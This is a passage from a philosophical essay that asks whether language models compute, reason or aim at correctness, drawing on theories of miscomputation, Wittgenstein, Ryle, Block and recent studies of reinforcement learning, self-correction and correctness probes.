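Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero show in *Miscomputation* (2013) that even Turing's distinction leaves out a good deal. They classify errors by whether they arise in a system's specification, design, implementation or running, and a malfunction is only one type. The display with the missing carry would look the same whether the customer described the job wrongly, the designer misunderstood the description, a programmer left out a line or a wire melted, but a different person would have to fix it in each case.

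Chris Tucker's *How to Explain Miscomputation* (2018) offers the most helpful way to deal with the original choice between adding badly and computing something else. He separates what a system computes from what it should compute. The system's internal structure determines the first, while the second depends partly on its wider circumstances. A system miscomputes when it computes in a way it shouldn't. Our adder therefore computes ⊕ but should compute ordinary sums.

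Tucker's approach lets us accept the strongest part of each rival account. A causal test can establish that the device computes ⊕, and the device's function or specification can explain why that is a fault. A technician repairing the device has to know both what the circuit does and what it is supposed to do. The approach leaves open where the norms come from, but it shows that we can often agree on the device's behaviour without settling that question.

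### A machine that nobody made

In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein asks whether a calculating machine calculates. He imagines one that came into existence by accident. Someone accidentally presses its keys, or an animal walks over them, and it calculates the product of 25 and 20. Nobody specified what this machine should do or wanted to know the product. A causal account can still count the process as multiplication if the parts interact in the right way. On Piccinini's account, it's doubtful that the machine computes anything until someone uses it.

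Wittgenstein's answer depends on whether the signs are used outside mathematics. He says it is essential to mathematics that its signs are also "employed in mufti" (in civilian clothes). People use numerals to count chairs and measure cloth, and this gives the signs their meaning. He adds that changing one arrangement of chairs into another isn't a logical inference if the arrangements have no use in language apart from the change.

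This helps classify calculations that serve only as decoration. The sum on the café wall consists of numerals that customers also use to pay their bills, so they can read it as a calculation even though the decorator didn't calculate it. Another people might produce rows of figures by our rules of multiplication, but only to make attractive patterns. If they never counted or measured anything, Wittgenstein's remark implies that they would be playing a game with signs and not doing mathematics, however carefully they followed the rules. They would lack a use for the results, which is different from lacking the aim to get each one right.

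He also imagines people who find calculating machines in nature but can't open the cases. They use the machines to make predictions, as we use calculation, but for them running a machine is a kind of experiment. In Turner's terms, they have a theory of the machines but no specification. If a machine began to drop carries, they would learn something new about it, and they might call it broken only later.

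Wittgenstein's view of correct results is stricter. According to *The Grammar of Calculation*, a chapter on his philosophy of mathematics, he holds that 400 is the product of 25 and 16 because correct multiplication yields it, and that arriving at 400 is not what makes the multiplication correct. This fits the wider view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein's Philosophy of Mathematics* attributes to him, that the path of a proof doesn't exist until people construct it. Someone who guesses or copies 400 has the right number but hasn't connected it to the question by calculating.

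The chapter concludes that "a miscalculated addition is no addition at all". If this were a claim about people, it would mean that nobody can add badly, so it is more plausible as a claim about the operation. Under the rules of addition, 47 + 36 cannot be 73. The chapter also gives the product of 37 and 48 as 745, when it is 1776. Readers can recognize this as a mistake about multiplication because the rules of multiplication determine a different result.

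It also describes the written carries in a sum such as 345 + 786 = 1131 as a trace of the calculation, like footprints on a beach. The small 1s above the columns show which steps someone took, unless someone just copied them as decoration.

### Computing without reasoning

The accounts differ mainly in what they need in order to call 73 a mistake.

| Account | What the adder does | What could make 73 a mistake |
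|---|---|---|
| Simple mapping | Computes ⊕ | Nothing in the mapping |
| Geiger and colleagues | Computes ⊕ if the wire is permanently cut | A task against which we judge it |
| Piccinini | Adds wrongly | Its function |
| Dewhurst | Depends on the perspective | The perspective of whoever explains it |
| Turner | Violates its specification, if that requires addition | Someone's decision to treat a description as the standard |
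| Tucker | Computes ⊕ but should add | Norms that depend on its wider circumstances |

None of these accounts requires the adder to aim at the correct result. Turner's account requires an aim somewhere, because only an agent can adopt a specification, but that agent may be a long-dead designer. Piccinini's requires the device to have a function, which can come from the goals of its makers and users. On the mapping and causal accounts, a device can compute without an aim, a specification or a function, and we need an external standard only to judge whether it has computed what we wanted.

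Even if computation doesn't require aiming at the correct result, the decorator isn't computing products. Suppose someone changes 1410 to 1510 in the photograph of the working for 47 × 36. The decorator will copy 1510 but still paint 1692 at the bottom, because he copies his last line from the last line of the photograph. If a technician made the same change inside a calculator that adds its stored products, the calculator would show 1792. Only the calculator's total depends on the earlier products in the way the algorithm requires, and we can describe this difference without mentioning aims.

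A calculator can compute without reasoning, at least if reasoning requires a regulating aim, as McHugh and Way think, or accepting one thing because of another, as Wright and Vermaire do. Language models run on digital computers, so they compute too, in the sense that the hardware calculates a probability for each possible next token. That doesn't mean they compute the product of 47 and 36 when they write out the steps. If a model wrote 272 for 47 × 6, the line would contain an error of conclusion, but the computer might have calculated every probability exactly as its program required.

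## Can imitating reasoning be a way of reasoning?

Language models learned to write out steps from texts by people who were working things out, so their chains of thought at least imitate reasoning. But an imitation of something isn't always a case of it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave people drenched, and he thought it just as odd to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. Yet a program that simulates a mechanical adding machine, wheel by wheel, and shows 83 for 47 + 36 seems to have added the numbers.

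The difference comes from what makes something a storm or an addition. A storm consists of moving air and water, and a simulation keeps the relations between pressure, temperature and wind speed but not the air and water themselves. On most accounts of computation, addition consists of relations like these, whether they hold between brass wheels or electrical charges, so a simulation of addition leaves out nothing essential.

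Weddings work differently again, because a marriage depends on the standing that other people and institutions give to the words of the ceremony. Two actors can speak all of those words on stage without getting married, however accurate their performance.

Whether imitating reasoning counts as reasoning depends on what reasoning requires. If it consists of transitions between suitably structured representations, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think, then an imitation that makes those transitions is reasoning, just as a simulation of addition really adds. If it requires conscious attitudes, as Broome thinks, a simulation might lack them, as a simulated storm lacks rain. And if a reasoner has to be answerable to other people, producing the right steps isn't enough, just as saying wedding vows in a play doesn't make the actors married.

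Even for addition, only some kinds of imitation count as adding. A film of the adding machine also shows 83, but like the decorator, it does not add, because changing a wheel in one frame would not affect later frames.

### Winks, parodies and rehearsals

In two essays from the late 1960s, *Thinking and Reflecting* and *The Thinking of Thoughts*, Gilbert Ryle discussed how one outward performance can be several different things. In his best-known example, one boy's right eyelid twitches involuntarily, another boy winks as a secret signal to a friend, and a third parodies the second boy's clumsy wink. The third boy may also practise his parody alone in front of a mirror. A "thin" description, on which an eyelid contracts, fits all these cases equally well. A "thick" description includes what the boy is doing by contracting it, such as signalling, mocking or rehearsing.

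A recording of someone saying "seven sixes are forty-two, carry the four" is similarly thin. The speaker could be a pupil working out a product, an actor learning his lines or a classmate mocking the pupil's laborious manner.

Someone can parody a calculation and calculate at the same time. Suppose a classmate is mocking the way a pupil does sums aloud, and someone shouts "58 times 23". He carries on in the pupil's voice until he reaches 1334, which is correct. He had no script for this, so unless he was lucky or a friend whispered the answer, he must have calculated while he was mocking the pupil. Imitating someone doing unfamiliar sums is a way of calculating if the imitator has to work out what that person would say.

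Ryle also asked what Rodin's statue *Le Penseur* (The Thinker) is doing. A man muttering the steps of a proof might be reciting one he knows or trying to find one. In Ryle's view, a man trying to find a proof tries out moves without yet knowing whether they lead anywhere. This is a thick description because it covers his purpose as well as his words. When a language model writes "wait" and goes back over an earlier line, the text fits the thin description of someone exploring a problem, which covers only the words. Whether the thick description also fits depends on facts about the model that the text doesn't show.

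### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued against judging intelligence by output alone. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour. At each turn, their machine finds one that begins with everything typed so far and types the next reply from it. The machine could pass an hour-long version of Turing's imitation game, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster and that the intelligence in its replies was the programmers'. The collection would be far too large for anyone to build the machine, but Block's argument requires only that it be possible in principle.

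A small version for multiplication would be easy to build. There are 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and a phone could store three lines of correct working for each pair. Asked for 47 × 36, it would show the pupil's lines. The phone would give correct steps for every question in its range but, like the decorator, wouldn't calculate any line from the others.

A device's size is evidence of whether it only looks up stored answers. A table for pairs of ten-digit numbers would need about 10²⁰ entries, so a pocket-sized device that handled them all correctly would have to work some other way. Millière and Buckner use similar considerations to argue that language models aren't literally machines of Block's kind. The models memorize some passages word for word, but they also write text that doesn't occur in their training data, and their capacity for memorizing is limited.

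Sceptics can instead hold a subtler view, that models interpolate and so handle a new problem well only if it is close enough to examples from training. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, for instance, suspects that much apparent reasoning is closer to retrieval. This is an empirical claim, so Block's thought experiment can't settle it.

### "It only predicts the next word"

Millière and Buckner divide accounts of reasoning into demanding ones, which require someone to revise her attitudes for reasons, and naturalistic ones, which describe reasoning by its function or its computations. If language models have no beliefs or intentions, they cannot reason on the demanding accounts. Some critics try to reach the same conclusion from how the models work.

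Murray Shanahan was cautious about this in December 2022, almost two years before the first reasoning models. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he considers someone who types "All humans are mortal and Socrates is human therefore". In his view, this person is asking the model which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing, rather than telling it to deduce anything. "Socrates is mortal" is a good answer to that question.

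Shanahan thought that a simple question-answering system of this kind had no beliefs, because it couldn't check its words against the world. He found reasoning harder to rule out, since logic doesn't depend on what the words are about. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever "squirgle" and "splonky" mean.

He was still wary because he thought models reach correct conclusions by mimicking well-formed arguments. After "brink, brank -> brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy", a model will probably continue "crick, crack ->" with "cruck". He described chain-of-thought prompting as the same sort of pattern completion, which isn't guaranteed to preserve truth. People can trust a theorem prover, a program that derives theorems by explicit rules, because its causal structure mirrors the structure of valid inference. To trust a language model in the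 same way, they would have to examine its internals and find a similar mechanism.

Shanahan therefore left the question open, but his account of further training now looks too simple. He held that training on people's ratings only slightly skews the model's distribution, so that a user is now asking which words *that raters would approve of* are likely to come next. On that account, a user of a model that DeepSeek trained by rewarding correct answers is asking which words are likely to come next *and lead to a correct answer*, and answering that question well is hard to distinguish from solving the problem.

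Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, puts a stronger denial in mathematical form. He starts from definitions of reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically. He then describes next-token prediction as a Markov kernel, κ_θ(· | x), which gives the probabilities of possible next tokens after a text x for a network with weights θ. Only a limited number of the most recent tokens can affect the next one.

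In this framework, being logical is a kind of stability. If t is a rewording that preserves the logic of a text, a perfectly logical model should respond to x and t(x) in the same way. The model comes close to this if

d(κ_θ(· | x), κ_θ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

for a small ε, where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of tokens. Similarly, if a rule such as modus ponens leads from x to y, the model should satisfy κ_θ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ for a small δ. Suppose that a model gives "282" a probability of 98% after "47 × 6 =" but only 90% after "6 × 47 =". Then ε must be at least 0.08, and δ must be at least 0.10 to cover both cases.

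A language model learns regularities in its training data, and Højer concludes that any logic in its output is only the logic of that data. He prefers to call what the model does "inference" in the statistical sense of generalizing from a sample, which is much less than philosophers usually mean by the word. He grants that a chain of thought lets a model solve more kinds of problems, but attributes this to more accurate statistical inference.

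Højer's measures are useful for testing how stable a model is, but the Markov description does little to show that the model doesn't reason. Any digital computer with finite memory, including one running a theorem prover, fits such a description because its present state and input determine what it does next. The remaining objection is that nothing guarantees a model's logical consistency, but if any instability ruled out reasoning, people wouldn't reason either. Millière and Buckner point out that people accept an invalid syllogism more readily if they find its conclusion believable, and that Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found the same tendency in language models.

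### Explanations without testing

In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) look at abduction, a more everyday kind of reasoning that goes from an effect to a plausible cause. A person who comes home to a wet lawn may conclude that it rained, though a sprinkler could also explain it. In their example, a user tells a model that Alice found Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor beside a spilt cup of coffee. The model suggests that he slipped on the coffee, or that he fainted and dropped the cup, and then calls the slip plausible because of the spill.

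This reads like an investigator weighing hypotheses. Floridi and colleagues think the model is reproducing the form of such explanations from its training data. On their account, its core is "stochastic" (it works by probabilities), and it only appears to perform abduction. They draw on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between discovering a hypothesis and justifying it. A language model can suggest hypotheses, but in their view it doesn't test them against reality unless people connect it to other systems.

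That lack of testing is a better reason for doubt than the use of probabilities. A detective who produced excellent theories but never checked one would be doing only half her job. But the claim that models don't test their hypotheses is less convincing for models that go back over their own work, as DeepSeek's did. Floridi and colleagues reply that even hidden reasoning steps come from token completion. This reply works only if a process can't be both token completion and hypothesis testing, and assuming that it can't is the redescription fallacy.

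They also attribute cases in which models outperform people to the models' exposure to many similar problems. This explanation is less plausible for the nine Erdős problems that an AI system settled in the May trial, since no text contained their solutions. The trial does support their view in another way, because the system relied on Lean to check the proofs. But relying on a checker does not by itself show that the system wasn't reasoning, since a mathematician who asks a colleague to check her proof has usually done some reasoning herself.

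### Is the behaviour enough?

Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that imitating reasoning can be a way of reasoning. They understand reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and they think this ability can be "purely behavioral". In their view, a model that imitates someone thinking aloud, uses what it has written and corrects itself can produce information it didn't start with. They think critics should stop calling these models "stochastic parrots", because a parrot doesn't learn anything from its own remarks.

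Kempt and Lavie's best evidence comes from how people reason. Children learn to reason partly by copying others, and adults use rules of thumb whose basis they don't understand. Many people can divide fractions by turning the second one upside down and multiplying, but few could say why it works. If this counts as reasoning, understanding every step can't be a requirement. Kempt and Lavie therefore treat simulated reasoning as a subset of what people do when they reason. They accept that simulated reasoning is brittle, since a wrong step early can spoil everything after it and the models lack common sense.

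The phrase "one's own intellectual capacity" causes the difficulty. Block's machine solves problems and gives its users new information. To exclude it, Kempt and Lavie would have to say that looking up a reply isn't an intellectual capacity, but that is a claim about what happens inside the machine. So behaviour alone isn't enough, even by their own definition. They also describe the models' way of reasoning, awkwardly, as both "fundamentally different" from ours and a subset of it. They do show that many demanding accounts of reasoning set a higher standard for machines than people set for one another.

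### Can a model make a mistake of its own?

Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that looking inside a language model wouldn't settle whether it reasons. He draws on Wittgenstein's distinction between conforming to a pattern and following a rule. On his reading, someone follows the rule of addition only as part of a practice in which others can challenge her, correct her and ask her to justify what she did. People can assess what a language model writes as right or wrong, but in his view the model doesn't commit itself to it. If it writes 272 for 47 × 6, the answer is wrong, but Fenoglio would say the model has broken no commitment.

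He calls the test "positional" because it concerns someone's place among other people. People decide whether the model's output is correct, bear responsibility for using it and give it whatever standing it has. Improving the model's abilities would not change this, just as better acting would not make a stage wedding a real marriage. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

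This explains why nobody sensibly blames a model for a mistake the way a teacher blames a careless pupil. But as an account of reasoning, it gives other people too large a role. A castaway who calculates how long her food will last has nobody to answer to, but if she miscalculates, the mistake is still hers and she may go hungry. Fenoglio could reply that she learned arithmetic in a community that held her to its rules. That reply wouldn't apply to Call's apes, who seem to work out which cup holds the reward without ever having had to justify a choice. Being answerable to others may be necessary for making an assertion or giving a proof, but not for drawing a conclusion.

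### "Just" predicting the next line of a proof

The LessWrong post *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y* criticizes the contrast that many denials rely on, where X is usually something impressive, such as causal reasoning, and Y is something dull, such as predicting tokens. It proposes that if two tasks reduce to each other, it is meaningless to ask which one a machine is "really doing".

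In computer science, task X reduces to task Y if every algorithm that solves Y can be used to solve X without needing much more time, memory or other resources. A second version of the criterion counts physical resources such as energy and money. The motivation is that, according to the post, "this calculator adds numbers" means that someone who wanted to add numbers could use it to do so. The café wall doesn't pass this test for multiplication, because it helps only with 47 × 36.

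We can apply the criterion to proofs. Let X be the task of proving a given theorem, and let Y be the task of writing a correct next line, given the theorem and a correct partial proof.

- X reduces to Y. Give the predictor the theorem, add the line it supplies, and repeat until the proof is complete.
- Y reduces to X. Give a prover the theorem and the lines so far, ask it to finish the proof, and take the first line of what it adds.

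So a machine that always predicted a correct next line of a proof would also be proving theorems. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that "just predicting" rules out proving.

The task in pretraining, however, is to predict what somebody actually wrote. A prover helps little in predicting an author's favourite phrases, and not at all in predicting her mistakes. If a careless pupil is about to write 242 for a product, the predictor should predict 242 even if the multiplication is wrong. Small errors also accumulate. A predictor whose lines are each correct with an independent probability of 99% will complete a 100-line proof without a mistake only about 37% of the time. One commenter on the post objects that exact reductions are rare, and that it matters how a system behaves where they fail. The game engine Godot makes scenes look realistically lit, but it uses shortcuts that don't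 correspond to how light behaves, so anyone who treated it as a simulator of light could be badly wrong about a room full of odd mirrors.

Another commenter argues that people sometimes want to know how a machine works inside rather than what it outputs. Early researchers expected a machine to need general strategic thinking to play chess, but engineers eventually built excellent chess programs that could do nothing else. Someone replies that nobody claims these programs think strategically, and that it would still be silly to deny that they play chess.

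Both commenters have a point, because proving is an achievement in Ryle's sense, whereas reasoning is an activity. It is natural to say that anything that reliably produces valid proofs proves theorems. An enormous table of correct proofs would meet that criterion, and it would solve X and Y equally well, because the definition of reduction doesn't specify how the original algorithm gets its results. But the table wouldn't reach its proofs by reasoning.

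### A simulated mathematician

Some AI safety researchers think of a language model as a simulator. The preceding text suggests a certain kind of writer, and the model continues as that writer would. On this view, a chain of thought describes the behaviour of a simulated character. It doesn't record the network's computation, just as pages from a fictional mathematician's notebook don't record how the novelist wrote them.

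A formula in the discussion of the LessWrong post expresses the idea. In slightly simpler notation, it is

P(next | text) = Σ_s P(s | text) × P_s(next | text).

Each s is a possible character, P(s | text) is the probability of that character given the text so far, and P_s is how that character would continue. Suppose the writer is equally likely to be careful or careless. The careful writer has a 99% chance of writing 282 for 47 × 6, and the careless one has a 5% chance. The model should give 282 a probability of 52%. If an earlier line contains a slip that the careful writer would make 1% of the time and the careless one 90% of the time, the probability of 282 falls to about 6%. An ideal simulator would therefore continue a bad piece of working badly, even if it could have produced the right answer, just as the teacher reproduces a particular mistake for her class.

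One participant in the discussion asks whether the formula describes what happens inside a model or is only one way of writing down its probabilities. This matters because a distribution can have this form even if nothing in the network corresponds to a character.

Critics of the simulator view also dispute the idea that the text is only a description. Models do better on some tasks when they write a chain of thought than when engineers train them to answer immediately, and the benefit can remain even if someone paraphrases the chain or writes part of it by hand. The critics conclude that in these cases the model reasons through the text, as a person thinking aloud reasons through spoken words.

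The two views can be combined. A novelist who wants her mathematician character to solve a new equation correctly has to solve it herself, and she may well do so by writing the character's notebook page. The page is both fiction about the character and the novelist's own working, though it need not describe all of her thinking.

### What to look for inside

If reasoning is like addition, whether an imitation reasons depends on its mechanism. Millière and Buckner use the philosopher Nicholas Shea's distinction between content-specific and non-content-specific processes to say what researchers should look for. A content-specific process depends on what the words are about, as when "Curiosity killed the" leads to "cat". A non-content-specific process works the same way on any content, as modus ponens does even with a made-up word like "squirgles".

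Neural networks can learn processes of the second kind. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network of the type used in language models on simple programs. For example, a program might set a to 7, b to a and c to b, and the network would have to give the value of c. The network relied on shallow shortcuts early in training, but later learned to follow the chain of assignments, whatever the variables and values were. The researchers confirmed this by changing the network's internal states and observing the effects, a kind of test that the film of the adding machine would fail.

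Training on a record of behaviour can also produce an internal model of what the record is about. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board in its internal states, and when they changed a square in that representation, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. Later work suggested that the network tracks the board with many local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent method.

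The evidence is less clear for large models trained on ordinary text. Millière and Buckner report that Kim and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism for syllogisms that worked regardless of content, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model could override it when a valid conclusion was unbelievable. Such a model might infer the conclusion of one syllogism and choose the conclusion of the next because it is familiar, while writing "therefore" in both.

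## In what sense could a language model aim at correctness?

A network may be able to apply a rule of logic to any content and still have no tendency to use it to get things right. On McHugh and Way's account, such a network wouldn't be reasoning. We can ask more precisely whether a language model aims at correctness by distinguishing the four relations in the examples: an external standard (the knife), a function (the heart), a regulating aim (chess) and a represented aim (house-building).

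An external standard clearly applies to a language model. If the model writes 47 × 6 = 272, the line is false. But arithmetic applies to the café wall too, so we learn nothing about the model from this. The other relations depend on how engineers train the network and what that training produces inside it.

### What pretraining rewards

Pretraining makes the tokens that actually came next more probable by reducing a number called the loss. For a text of many tokens, this is

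loss = −Σ_i log P(token_i | token_1, …, token_{i−1}).

Suppose a model treats each number as a single token and, after "47 × 6 =", gives 282 a probability of 95% and 272 a probability of 5%. The next token adds about 0.05 to the loss (using natural logarithms) if the text continues with 282, and about 3 if the writer mistakenly wrote 272.

Suppose also that 95% of the training texts with this product give 282 and 5% give 272. The model above then has the lowest possible average loss, about 0.20. A model that assigned 99.9% probability to the true product and 0.1% to the false one would have an average loss of about 0.35. So pretraining penalizes a model for being right more often than the people who wrote its texts.

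Pretraining selects a network for matching text, whether or not the text is correct. It can still produce an ability to calculate, because people get simple multiplications right far more often than they make any particular mistake, and a network that can multiply will be better at predicting the worked examples in a textbook.

A company that pretrains a model usually wants it to do more than match text. If functions can come from the goals of makers and users, as Piccinini thinks, the finished model may have the function of answering correctly, as a calculator does. A wrong answer would then be a malfunction, but that wouldn't show that the training had favoured correct steps.

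### One update on four attempts

Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is right, changes what training selects for. DeepSeek's method has the model make several attempts at the same question, such as four attempts at 47 × 36, and compares them.

| Trace | What the model writes | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47 × 30 = 1410; 47 × 6 = 282; 1410 + 282 = 1692 | 1 | +1 |
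| B | 47 × 30 = 1400; 47 × 6 = 292; 1400 + 292 = 1692 | 1 | +1 |
| C | 47 × 30 = 1410; 47 × 6 = 282; 1410 + 282 = 1682 | 0 | −1 |
| D | It's about 1600 | 0 | −1 |

The advantage measures how much better an attempt did than the others:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Here the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two right answers get +1 and the two wrong ones get −1. In a simplified version of the method, the update makes every token in A and B more probable and every token in C and D less probable.

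The update therefore reinforces B's false products as strongly as A's true ones, and discourages C's true products along with its bad addition. The true line 47 × 30 = 1410 appears in both A and C, so the two effects roughly cancel. The false line 47 × 30 = 1400 appears only in B, so the update reinforces it. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) accordingly says this kind of training offers "no guarantees of trace correctness".

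Four attempts are an unusually small sample, though, and errors seldom cancel as neatly as B's. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that correct chains do gain on average under certain conditions. Let p be the share of attempts with a correct and complete chain, α the probability that such a chain reaches the right answer, and β the probability that a flawed chain does. For a large group of attempts with standard deviation σ, the average advantages are

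correct chains: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ  
flawed chains: −p(α − β)/σ.

Suppose 40% of the chains are correct, and correct chains reach the right answer 90% of the time (α) while flawed ones do so 30% of the time (β). Correct chains then have an average advantage of about +0.72 and flawed ones about −0.48. This result depends on α being greater than β. If flawed chains that use a shortcut reach the right answer more often than correct chains do, the signs reverse and training favours the shortcut. Wen and colleagues accept that this can happen when a model has picked up misleading associations in pretraining.

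They also tested whether such training improves the chains in practice, by comparing a model with 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the chain were correct. On two recent editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the trained model did better however many attempts they allowed, up to 1,024. The difference was much less clear on some easier tests, and the trained model did no better on a set containing many physics problems.

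When the researchers repeated the training themselves, the share of right answers with a correct chain of reasoning rose steadily. But even once the model answered most of the easy training questions correctly, a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. A smaller language model judged the chains in all these tests. The researchers had it check each chain several times and inspected some of its verdicts by hand, but it may still have missed plausible-looking errors.

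### Are the steps supposed to be correct?

This training gives the model the function of reaching right answers, at least if selection is enough to give something a function. It doesn't follow that the steps have the function of being correct. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function, because only the pumping helped animals survive. Similarly, the steps have the function of being correct if the model relies on correct steps to reach the answer, but not if it would have reached the answer anyway.

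Which of these they resemble varies from task to task. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model separately on 40 kinds of puzzle. To measure how much its answers depended on its chains, they cut each chain off at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full chain. If the probability hardly changes, the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote any steps.

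Accuracy improved with training, but this measure of dependence fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended close to zero on 18. It rose reliably only where accuracy increased by more than 50 percentage points. On the tasks where the chains mattered little by the end, training the model to answer without any steps worked about as well. The steps on those tasks are probably like the thump. This result isn't inevitable, since a small set of good worked examples before the reinforcement learning made the chains matter more.

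Engineers can also reward the steps directly, using what the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls process rewards. Their advantage is that they can assign credit to particular parts of a solution. A grader who checked whether each line was correct, given the lines above it, would mark A's three lines 1, 1, 1. B's lines would get 0, 0, 1, because the sum in the last line, 1400 + 292 = 1692, is correct. C's would get 1, 1, 0, so the update could discourage C's faulty addition without discouraging its products.

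Ordinary prose is hard to check this way, but logic problems are easier. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converts the steps of a model's logical reasoning into a form that a program can verify, and trains the model on the results. It reports average improvements of 6.39% and 5.00% over strong alternatives with two families of models. When training rewards steps for being correct, they have the function of being correct, even if the answer doesn't depend on them.

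Some step rewards measure how useful a step is for reaching the right answer, and a useful step needn't be valid. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) has the model produce several answers from each intermediate point in a chain, and rewards steps according to how often those answers are right. If the model usually recovered from writing 47 × 30 = 1400, that false line would barely lower the score, and a true but irrelevant line wouldn't raise it.

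So a model's steps can have the function of being correct, of leading to correct answers, or neither, depending on its training. Since most companies publish few details about how they train their models, a user reading a chain of thought often can't tell which.

### Does the model correct its mistakes?

Self-correction is part of having a regulating aim, and its best-known sign in language models is the word "wait" in DeepSeek's chains of thought. Kambhampati and colleagues warn against treating such words as evidence of self-correction. A person who says "aha" is usually reporting a sudden change of mind, but when a model produces the word, the only change is one more token in its input. Human writing contains many corrections, so a model could learn to write "wait" without detecting any error.

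Researchers plant errors in models' chains of thought to find out whether the models respond to them. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the chains of four reasoning models and let the models continue. In one case, the mistake led the chain to conclude that the answer was $20, but the model then gave the correct final answer, $18.

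On GSM8K problems, the three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family gave the right answer after a wrong chain in 55% to 78% of cases, and openly corrected the chain in fewer than 6%. By contrast, Qwen3-4B, a model from another family, recovered within the chain in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and in 81.9% on a harder set of mathematics problems.

Phan and colleagues believe that the R1 models detected the error without saying so. Memorized answers seem unlikely to explain the effect, because it persisted on new problems. It also persisted when the researchers hid the question from the model, although a chain may repeat enough of the question for the model to solve it again. Either way, the R1 models seem to have corrected their answers but not their steps. If this shows that a regulating aim is at work, the aim is to get the answer right.

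Models rarely recover in this way from errors they make themselves. In ordinary chains on the same sets of problems, a wrong conclusion was followed by a right answer in at most 1.9% of cases. The models may have corrected themselves more often than that, because the researchers compared only the chain's conclusion with the final answer and so didn't count mistakes fixed partway through. Still, a planted mistake is often one the model wouldn't have made, which probably makes it easier to notice.

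Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the ability to notice an error from the tendency to correct it. He gave 14 models without special reasoning training the same mistake in two places, either in the user's message or in what appeared to be the model's own reply. He defined the "blind spot" as

1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message).

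The models' average blind spot was 64.5%. A model with that blind spot that recovered from the user's mistakes 80% of the time would recover from its own only 28.4% of the time. The models often had the knowledge they needed to correct a mistake but didn't use it. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

Tsui thinks the training data explains the blind spot. Collections of model answers for ordinary posttraining contain hardly any corrections, while those from reasoning models contain many. Additional training on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76%. This suggests that self-correction is partly a habit that models learn from examples. But people also learn to check their work from examples, so learning it this way doesn't rule out that it is a regulating aim.

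Other studies also find that models are poor judges of their own work. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B identified flawed reasoning in 44.1% of trials when another model had written it, but in only 17.3% when the reasoning was its own. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports more favourable results. Every model tested recovered from some planted errors, including models without special training in self-correction, though the errors made all except DeepSeek-R1 noticeably less accurate.

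Telling a model to review its work can also make its answers worse. *MatSciBench* (2025) reports that when five models reviewed their answers to materials science questions, they made 342 answers worse and 233 better. Most of the answers that got worse had been correct, and the model changed them after wrongly identifying a mistake. Models can also fail to fix real mistakes. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that four open models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even with help locating the error.

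Most of these experiments used small or older models, because researchers need to edit a model's text or look inside it, and companies seldom allow this with their best systems. Newer models may well correct themselves better. Even so, the results make it hard to say that language models in general either have or lack a regulating aim. Qwen3-4B's open corrections look much more like a regulating aim than a habit of writing "wait" at random would.

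### Signals of a right answer

A regulating aim also needs something inside the process that distinguishes success from failure. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for such a signal in the hidden states of six reasoning models. Hidden states are the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes each token. The researchers split the models' chains into passages, each ending in an intermediate answer, and had another language model mark each answer right or wrong. They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the mark from the hidden state at the end of the passage.

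One measure of a probe's success is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would achieve 0.5, while the probes generally achieved more than 0.7, and one exceeded 0.9 on difficult competition problems. A tenth of the way through a passage, before the model had written the answer, a probe's accuracy was already within 14% of its peak of 79%.

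The probes worked less well on kinds of problems they weren't trained on. With one model, a probe trained on school arithmetic scored 0.82 on similar problems but only 0.56 on logic puzzles. The probe may therefore have detected signs that usually accompany correct arithmetic, such as the question being easy, rather than a general representation of correctness.

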